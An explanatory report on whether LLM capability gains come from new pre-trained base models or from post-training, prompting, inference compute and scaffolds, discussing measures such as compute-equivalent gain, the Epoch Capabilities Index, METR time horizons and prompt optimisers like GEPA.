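# New language models or better use of existing ones: where capability gains come from

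## What is a new model, and what is an improved old one?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such networks. These products have become much more capable since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of the gains came from training new networks from scratch. Others came from getting more out of existing networks through further training, better instructions, more computation per answer, and software that lets a model search files or run programs.

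A new model and an improved old one look much the same from outside, because in both cases a new name appears in a menu and test scores rise. Knowing what a working system consists of helps to tell them apart.

### The layers of a system

Pre-training is the first phase and usually the longest. The developer runs a very large body of text through the network, which predicts each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right token more likely next time. The resulting network is the base model.

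Suppose a programmer reports that an invoicing program crashes whenever a customer has no invoices, and wants the code repaired. The base model supplies the knowledge needed for the repair, including how the programming language works, what invoicing code usually looks like, and why asking for the first item of an empty list fails. But a base model only continues text, so if it is given just the bug report, it may well generate more complaints from made-up users, because such complaints tend to follow bug reports on the web.

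Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights after that. In fine-tuning, the network learns from examples of good responses, so that it starts to answer requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, treats reinforcement learning from either source as one kind of method with different input data. A reasoning model is one that has learned by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Given the invoice bug, a post-trained model produces a patch instead of a fourth complaint, and a reasoning model is more likely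 to check whether the list should have been empty.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The prompt is the text someone gives the model, such as a bug report, the file that crashes, or an instruction to leave the database alone. If the file is missing, the model has to guess what is in it. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, as opposed to training it. More of it allows a longer chain of thought, or lets the system generate ten candidate patches and keep the one that passes the tests.

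The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and memory, and controls when it acts and when it stops. In a scaffold with a file search, an editor and a terminal, the model can find the invoice module, reproduce the crash, change the code, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Without a scaffold, the programmer has to run these steps and copy code and error messages to and from the model.

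The upper layers already mattered a great deal for this kind of work in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected some figures in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering problems, and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, GPT-4 as post-trained for release scored 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and scaffolding scored nearly 40%. These figures are no guide to present systems, and the last METR increase combines the effects of training and software. Still, according to Aschenbrenner, the same base model was used throughout the rise from 5% to nearly 40%.

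A model counts as new here if it has a newly pre-trained base, and as an improved old one if it keeps its base and changes in what is built on top of it. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend it improving aerodynamics and systems. Good teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert also thinks bigger base models can absorb a wider range of changes. If he is right, a new base also increases the gains from post-training, so the two sources of improvement can't be fully separated.

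### Why release names mislead

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, is the standard example. It did not carry the GPT name and users encountered it as a new model, but neither fact establishes whether it was a successor model.

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought. The company adds that the changes between a near-final version and the later releases were small post-training improvements and that "the base model remained the same". The card's section on data and training lists the kinds of text used in pre-training but names no earlier model as o1's parent.

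The link to GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024, is therefore an inference. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the research group Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and thinks the reasoning models it compared most likely took under 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is o3's base model* offers as evidence that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all have a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, of late 2023. This is only suggestive, since two base models could easily be trained on the same text. Another commenter replies that o1-mini may have had its own base model, so evidence about o3-mini need not apply to o3.

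OpenAI's own preference tests also fit the inference that o1 shares its base with GPT-4o. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had trained an existing base to reason, though a new base with the same training might show the same pattern. The two models probably do share a base. If so, o1's gain on hard science questions, which Epoch AI equates with about nine times the pre-training compute, came without a new base.

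Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to whether a model is new. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, despite its higher number, and focused on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI may also have used the name GPT-4.1 for both new and updated models. TubeGraph's machine-made summary of a podcast interview, which is weak evidence, describes the large version as a "mid-train" refresh of an older model and the mini and nano versions as new pre-trains. Outsiders can seldom check these details. The news item *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* lists parameter counts, architectures, training data and training methods as undisclosed for all five new models. Epoch AI thinks it very possible that o3 is based on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

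Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7*, published in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, that since GPT-4o OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a new frontier model that it then broadly deployed. If this is right, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all rest either on pre-training from around the time of GPT-4o or on smaller runs. The claim is not a disclosure by OpenAI. The phrase "broadly deployed" presumably excludes GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released but soon scheduled for removal. The report dates from November 2025, so it does not cover GPT-5.5 or anything else from 2026.

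Anthropic has sometimes been clearer about whether a model is new. It described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview quoted by Interconnects that most of the improvement at that stage had come from post-training and that a bigger base model was still on its way.

### Where reasoning training belongs

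Whether o1 was a new model also depends on a convention. In this report, a model is new only if it comes from a new pre-training run. Reasoning training and the rest of post-training count as improvements to an existing base. So does a "mid-train" refresh, because it also starts from weights the developer already has.

One reason for drawing the line there is that reasoning training cost little compared with pre-training, at least at first. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored close to o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning stage cost roughly $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra the share was under 1%, but that figure is less informative because Nvidia had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated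 by DeepSeek-R1.

Lambert gives a different reason, which is that he thinks reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour already latent in the base model. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems now achieves far more than the older method did with millions of worked examples, which would be strange if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. He calls this elicitation, meaning drawing out performance a model is already capable of.

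Yet reasoning training is more than a way to spend extra inference compute. The Decoder reported that researchers at Epoch AI used various prompting techniques to make GPT-4o generate many more tokens on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but could not match o1-preview's accuracy. A critic can fairly use this result to challenge the convention, arguing that if the prompting Epoch AI tried does not get o1's answers out of GPT-4o, then the training produced something new, whatever model it started from. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, given how much a base model has absorbed.

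Scale also blurs the line between a new model and an improved old one. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, a figure that Epoch AI takes to refer to the reasoning stage, and released it four months after o1. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that at this pace, reasoning training would match the total compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Improving an existing base could then take as much compute as training a new one. Improved models can also help train new bases. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, which was built on the previous base, V2.5.

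The convention is still worth keeping because it rests on a factual question, whether anyone pre-trained a new network, and leaves the dispute over elicitation open. However, it means that an "improved" model was not necessarily cheap to produce, and the improvement was not necessarily minor.

### How the question arose

The underlying argument predates ChatGPT. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. In 1997, a program using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation had already beaten methods built on knowledge of words and phonemes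 at a competition in the 1970s.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, learning and search. Search can mean computation at the moment of use, so the essay supports both larger training runs and more inference compute, without favoring either. It does argue against a scaffold that hard-codes an engineer's idea of how to fix a bug, which on Sutton's account should help for a while and then hinder further progress.

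When GPT-4 appeared, many people assumed that the next leap would come from a much larger GPT-5 within a couple of years, according to Understanding AI. Later in 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve existing models without expensive retraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises their survey, which sorts the techniques into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating better data for fine-tuning. Most improved performance on the relevant benchmarks by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in pre-training compute would, a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues call all of these techniques "post-training enhancements", a broader category than post-training in the sense above because it includes better prompts and scaffolds, which require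 no training.

In Situational Awareness, published the year after, Aschenbrenner called much the same family of improvements "unhobbling". He divided progress into more computing power, algorithms that yield better base models, and unhobbling, which removes obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model is handicapped if it must answer a hard mathematics problem instantly, and letting it work step by step removes that handicap. His list also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaffolds, tools, longer context and later rounds of post-training. Calling these changes unhobbling assumes that the base model already has the abilities they bring out. Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, and thought this would probably take a better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that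 much better". OpenAI released o1-preview a few months later.

### Why forecasters keep the two apart

The two kinds of gain differ greatly in cost. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, if a model like GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the reasoning techniques might reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. These figures are orders of magnitude, and they leave out the experiments that come before a final training run, on which OpenAI had been spending more. The techniques in the Davidson survey all had one-time costs below 10% of the cost of pre-training, often below 0.1%. But some multiplied the cost of every answer by up to about 100, which shifts the expense from the training budget to whoever runs the model.

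New models and improvements to old ones also take different amounts of time to produce. A large pre-training run takes months, and somebody has to build the computing cluster first. An engineer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Post-training falls in between. According to TubeGraph's summary, the intense phase of training and experiment for GPT-4.1 lasted about three months. All of this work uses the same limited stock of chips, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* describes a three-way trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference in which pre-training had recently fared worst.

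Only a few companies can pay for pre-training at the frontier, but far more people can write a scaffold or fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Davidson and colleagues concluded from this that a regulator who watches only the owners of huge clusters will miss part of the progress, and that a developer's safety rules should include a "safety buffer" for the capabilities people will later get out of a model already in use.

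A forecaster has little evidence for extrapolating the upper layers, though. Capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, according to an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter. Its author suspects that better data was the main cause. The author also found too little public information on post-training compute to work out a trend.

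## How can the two kinds of gain be measured on one scale?

Subtracting test scores is the simplest way to compare two gains, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a better scaffold raises one system from 45% to 55% on a coding benchmark, while a new base model raises another from 85% to 95%. Both systems gain ten points, but the scaffold cuts failures from 55 to 45 per hundred tasks, while the new base model cuts them from 15 to 5.

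A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the same improvement in ability changes it less near either end. The usual correction is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success: ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks a system solves. On this scale, the scaffold added 0.40 and the new base model added 1.21, three times as much. A rise from 5% to 15% also counts as 1.21, and a rise from 1% to 3% counts as 1.12, though the latter would be hard to see on an ordinary chart.

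Logits are infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, and near those scores a small change in accuracy moves them a lot. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer takes a model from 98% to 99%, which counts for as much as a climb from 50% to 67%. If the answer key has a few mistakes, differences between scores near the top mostly reflect those mistakes. Logits also don't solve the problem of comparing benchmarks, because nobody can say whether a gain of half a logit on arithmetic is worth the same as half a logit on law.

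### Compute as a common unit

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) gets round this. Davidson and colleagues, who introduced it in their survey with Epoch AI, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
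4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

All of the training should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer splits the compute budget between model size and data so that no run using less compute would perform as well.

In *Toolformer*, for example, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included. The resulting model could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator or a question-answering system without instructions on when to do so.

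On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, plain GPT-J scored 7.5% and Toolformer scored 40.4%. Nobody had trained a plain model that reached 40.4%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 20 times GPT-J's training compute, scored 14.0%. If scores rise with compute, C′, the compute a plain model would need to reach 40.4%, must be larger than GPT-3's, so the CEG is above 20. Toolformer also beat GPT-3 on completing factual statements and on questions about dates, scoring 27.3% to GPT-3's 0.8% on one test of dates.

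On open question answering, though, GPT-3 scored 65.9% on the TriviaQA benchmark and the tool-using model scored 48.8%. Davidson and colleagues therefore had to compare it with a weaker model, which had about seven times GPT-J's compute, and this gives a CEG above 7. The translator didn't consistently improve results on questions in foreign languages, so they put the CEG there at 1. The CEG for the same model with the same five tools thus ranges from 1 to above 20, depending on the task.

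Some of that gain did not come from the tools. When Schick and colleagues disabled the tool calls, their model still scored 14.8% on ASDiv, slightly more than GPT-3, apparently because it had been trained on so many texts with worked sums. On the factual statements, it passed 98.1% of the questions to its question-answering system, which is a separately trained language model. The CEG leaves out the compute used to train that second model. This hardly matters to a user, but it makes the factual result doubtful evidence of how much capability was latent in GPT-J.

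### Gains and costs in the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's results and ran no experiments of their own. For each technique, they generally took one paper and looked for a case where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The table gives a selection from their five categories. The one-time cost is the compute for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is the cost of an answer with the technique, as a multiple of the cost without it.

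| Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on one group of language tests, lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 |
| LATS, a coding agent | above 10 on short programming tasks | none | about 80 |
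| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, above 67 on hard mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning and human feedback) | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

LATS writes code, tests it, reflects on what failed and searches through a tree of alternatives. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 given only a few examples in its prompt. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 for LATS rests on outside estimates of how much compute OpenAI used for each model, since OpenAI has published neither figure. InstructGPT's very large CEG is based on human raters' preferences, which its training directly optimised.

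The compute a method uses matters as much as the gain it produces. With a second model checking 100 candidate solutions, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion, which saves a great deal of training compute. But the compute needed to run a model grows roughly with its size. Generating and checking 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the small model, or about seven times as much as one from the large model. Training the large model would therefore be better for anyone who expects to answer millions of questions. Toolformer saves compute in both training and running, apart from what the tools use.

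Measuring gains in compute also omits human labor. One refinement in the survey trains the verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution, which requires a one-time use of about 0.001% of training compute. It also needed 800,000 such judgements, or more than a thousand hours of work at five seconds each.

### Where the measure breaks down

Most of the entries are lower bounds, because the larger model in the comparison lost and nobody knows how much larger it would have had to be to catch up. They are still not cautious estimates, because Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair of models with the highest CEG when a benchmark offered several. They also warn that inventors of a technique tend to report it on the benchmarks where it does best. An entry of "above 9" is best read as what the technique did under favourable conditions.

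The CEG estimate for chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the test conditions, so the figure above 9 should be quoted together with the lower results from a second test. The higher figure comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. This made it easier for a smaller model reasoning step by step to match it. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family of models that probably didn't have this problem, and the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth, a set of algebra questions, gave a meaningless result because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. The new tests were also less mathematical than the old ones, so undertraining doesn't explain the whole drop.

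A CEG can also be large because extra training barely helps on the benchmark, so a large CEG doesn't necessarily mean the technique is especially strong. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to one set of mathematics results, they got a CEG of 1,200,000 for better data combined with majority voting (generating many answers and submitting the most common one). They considered some such estimates implausibly high. For many agents, the CEG doesn't exist, because a language model on its own cannot browse the web or run a program, and no amount of pre-training would make up for that.

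Even an accurate compute-equivalent gain (CEG) applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. Giving a model a calculator helps it with arithmetic, whereas more pre-training slightly improves almost all of its abilities, including ones nobody thought to test. So a technique with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is usually much less useful overall than training with five times the compute.

The entries also can't be multiplied to get a combined gain, because they come from different tests and because techniques that fix the same errors overlap. Solved examples, chain of thought and a verifier have CEGs above 26, 9 and 26, which would multiply to more than 6,000. GPT-4 probably took about 65 times the compute of GPT-3, so if the gains multiplied, these three methods would have taken GPT-3 far beyond GPT-4, which did not happen. When researchers added six techniques to DeepMind's AlphaCode one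 at a time, the combined CEG was about 6 on programming problems, and the last technique added nothing in that setting. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to estimate them.

Finally, a technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on the size of the model. When Schick and colleagues applied their method to a series of smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters mostly did not benefit from the tools. A technique may thus be useless on one model and valuable on a larger one, and whether to credit the technique or the model is then a matter of taste.

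### Months, hours and dollars

Other scales avoid some of these problems by giving up the link to training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and calibrated the scale on about 165 models. A single ECI value means nothing by itself, but differences between values can be compared and converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a gain of 5 points is worth roughly four months of progress at the frontier.

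*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, uses the index this way. It compares four pairs of models one product generation apart, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finds an average difference of about 12 points, or about ten months of progress. However, a new product generation need not have a new base model, and the ECI can't separate gains from a new base from gains from post-training, because it scores models as released. The paper also repeats two warnings from Epoch AI, that a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low score and that developers can tune their models to the benchmarks. In addition, a point has represented fewer months since 2024, because progress on the index has been faster than before.

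The time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The model fails about half the time at that length, so the horizon is not the length of work people can hand over, though readers easily mistake it for that. For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, its odds are two to one on two-hour tasks and four to one on one-hour tasks. It therefore reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of an hour or less.

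Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but measuring it requires long enough tasks. Once a model solves nearly all of them, few failures are left for estimating how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The result also depends on the kind of task, the speed of the human testers, and the scaffold, which is the software around the model. A longer horizon may therefore come from a better base model or just from a better scaffold.

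Another approach is to fix the accuracy and measure how much it costs a system to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues did this for open models, adjusting for falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes their estimate that the efficiency of running a model at a given quality improves about threefold a year. Customers care about this scale, and it includes the running costs that a CEG ignores. However, it only covers accuracy levels that some model has already reached. The essay also attributes most of the improvement to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. If so, the cheap model owes its quality to an expensive new model whose cost isn't counted.

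### Why every score is a lower bound

All of these scales start from test results, and a test result depends on how hard the tester tried. When a system repairs the invoicing program from the previous section, it has shown that the model can do it. When it fails, the tester has learned only that the model did not manage it with this prompt, these tools and this much time to think. Somebody may find a better setup next month. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do on that test, and elicitation determines how close the bound lies to the truth. (The bound concerns the test. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well and still be of little use elsewhere.)

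This is why Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer and want developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available. Comparisons between an old base and a new one need the same caution. If a developer tests the old model with a bare prompt and the new one with long reasoning and a terminal, the whole gain will appear to come from the new base. Testing a new model in software tuned for its predecessor can cause the opposite error. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work from 2024 in which METR found that elicitation made far more difference on certain agent tasks than the model version did.

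Published research seldom contains enough detail to correct for this. Gringras and Salahshoor collected 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used another language model to extract the details. It could read the full text of 4,766 of them. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Among those that tested a model that could use tools, 5.6% reported on tool use. Papers covered prompts much more often, with 71.9% describing their prompting strategy. But only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, gave every setting that applied. That rate rose from 0.6% for papers from 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026.

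Many papers also tested old models. The median paper used a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time, which is close to nine months of progress, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. This figure is less certain than the others because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date for the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with both a date and an ECI score, the median gap was 3.5 points, or about three months. Perhaps researchers who record the date are also more careful to use a recent model, in which case the typical gap lies between the two figures. The gap seems real, since it stayed positive under every assumption they tried. But they did not repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a better model or setup.

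Gringras and Salahshoor tried to show how much poor elicitation can lower a benchmark score, in what they call an illustration. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software benchmark. Then they removed advantages one after another, including reasoning, the scaffold and tools, until they reached 9.9%. They interpolated six of the nine steps from other public results. The other three rest on direct comparisons, but each comparison uses an older model as well as a weaker setup. This is apparently the most complete breakdown that public results allow for any benchmark, but it cannot separate the effect of the model from that of its configuration.

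### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers also apply the idea behind the CEG to a whole year of improvements. They estimate the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls in a year, and usually call this algorithmic progress. This rate can be used to convert a CEG into time. Serious estimates range from a threefold to a 60-fold gain in efficiency per year. A technique with a CEG of 9 is worth two years of algorithmic progress at the lowest rate and a little over six months at the highest.

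The lower figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The higher one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. This analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year, and the average, using weights the author chose by judgement, was 60-fold. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

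The estimates disagree partly because Ho and colleagues left out post-training and looked at an earlier period, and partly because data are scarce. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show a long trend. Trend lines like MIRI's are often based on a handful of models, and according to the essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter, this method has occasionally produced rates of 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models that use all the data at once need assumptions instead. The essay's author had assumed in one of his own papers that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and he concedes that without this assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. He now guesses a factor of 10 a year, though he admits that this guess could change from day to day. His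 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, which seems about right given the evidence.

It is also doubtful whether "algorithmic" is the right word, since much of the gain probably comes from better training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years. The author suggests that this factor might break down into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code that suits the machine, and 8 for better data. These are guesses, and the author disclaims any expertise, but they show how a large total gain can hide a modest contribution from algorithms. Distillation figures can mislead in the same way. DistilBERT, an early example from Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97% of the original model's performance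 for 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute needed to train the original.

The other complication is that some improvements bring larger gains as training compute increases. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing, but built larger models every year, the advantage over the old design would have kept growing, and the usual way of measuring efficiency would have shown steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gains to the Transformer and to one later correction in how developers balance model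 size against data. However, they ran their experiments at small scale and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to frontier models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to measure CEGs directly. Josephson's team trained a model of about 165 million parameters with and without certain improvements and compared how well it predicted text. Three changes that help at any size had a combined CEG of about 3.5. For changes whose benefit depends on scale, above all the Transformer itself, Josephson gives a CEG of 10 to 50 or more, but his team took that range from the literature and did not test it at several sizes. The experiments also left out post-training and everything that happens during use. If the pattern holds, the largest gains in pre-training efficiency go to developers who train large new base models, and nobody can add those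 gains to an existing model.

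## How much do better prompts and longer computation add?

After a model is trained, it is still easy to change its prompt and how much computation it uses to reply. Neither change requires access to the weights or the tools of a scaffold, so anyone with an account can experiment with both. The gains can be large, but they are easy to overstate. A better prompt may improve only the format of an answer, and a hundred attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which of them is right.

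### Examples and chains of thought

A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples first. A shop sorting customer complaints might give the model four correctly labeled complaints, then an unlabeled fifth. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. The examples mostly convey what the task is, which labels exist and how long an answer should be.

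Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, trace it to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues included worked steps in the examples in their prompts, and Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" could get a model to write out steps without any examples.

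Writing out intermediate steps helps partly because it gives the model more computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to give the answer to a five-step calculation in its first token, it must do all five steps within the computation for that token. If it first writes 200 tokens of working, it gets about 200 times as much computation and can refer back to its intermediate results. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which performance improved even though the intermediate tokens were meaningless.

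But the benefit depends a good deal on the task, as the widely differing estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggested. Sprague and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and found that written-out reasoning helped most on problems with a symbolic or step-by-step structure, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). In several other settings, a direct answer was about as good.

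Worked examples in a prompt also affect how much a model writes. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, longer examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The developers left examples out for harder problems because they can keep the model's reasoning too short.

Newer models were trained on so much worked reasoning that they write out steps unprompted, and giving them examples written by someone else can then worsen their performance. Pushkin and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The models included Mathstral, which is specialized for mathematics, and Llama, which is general-purpose.

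| Model | Question alone | With "step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The instruction still added 14 points to Llama's score. It added only 2.3 points to Mathstral's, and the examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style while it solves the problem. Consistent with this explanation, Mathstral's score recovered to as much as 85.5% when the examples were its own correct solutions. Developers often report few-shot scores when they release a model. For a model like Mathstral, these scores are too low, so a new technique will look better than it is if they are used as the baseline.

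How a tester reads the answers can affect the score more than better prompts or longer computation. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the final number after the marker used in the example, and 86.9% when the researchers asked Qwen to state the final number separately.

### Letting a program write the prompt

Language models can also write prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that improves a simple prompt by trial and error. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. The next round starts from a prompt in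 the pool that has the top score on at least one validation task and that no other prompt beats across the board. Always starting from the prompt with the best average score tends to limit the search to small refinements of a single idea.

GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini over six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%, and that of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2% to 54.9%. Much of the gain came from systems that do more than answer a prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini improved most on HotpotQA, from 38% to 69%. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from several documents. The system searches for these documents, and its new prompt contained detailed advice on writing search queries. Three of the six tasks, two in mathematics and one in following instructions, involve neither document search nor delegation to another model. On those three, the gains averaged about 7 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 3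 for Qwen3 8B.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, and GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts. The exception was AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, where reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 27.3% to 38.0% and GEPA raised it only to 32.0%.

Prompt optimisers add less to reasoning models, but can still improve their results on some tasks. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two of these models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 HotpotQA questions, this time with the documents supplied, GEPA improved neither model. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.6 points, and the search for Qwen ended with the one-line prompt it had started from.

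Most of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics seems to come from formatting. The winning prompt asks for only the boxed answer, with exact values instead of decimals and multiple-choice letters typeset as in the answer key. Qwen's gain looks more like better mathematics, since it solved 22 problems only with the new prompt and 3 only with the old one. But each response was limited to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning, and the new prompt made responses shorter. The limit may therefore have cut off some of those 22 answers under the old prompt.
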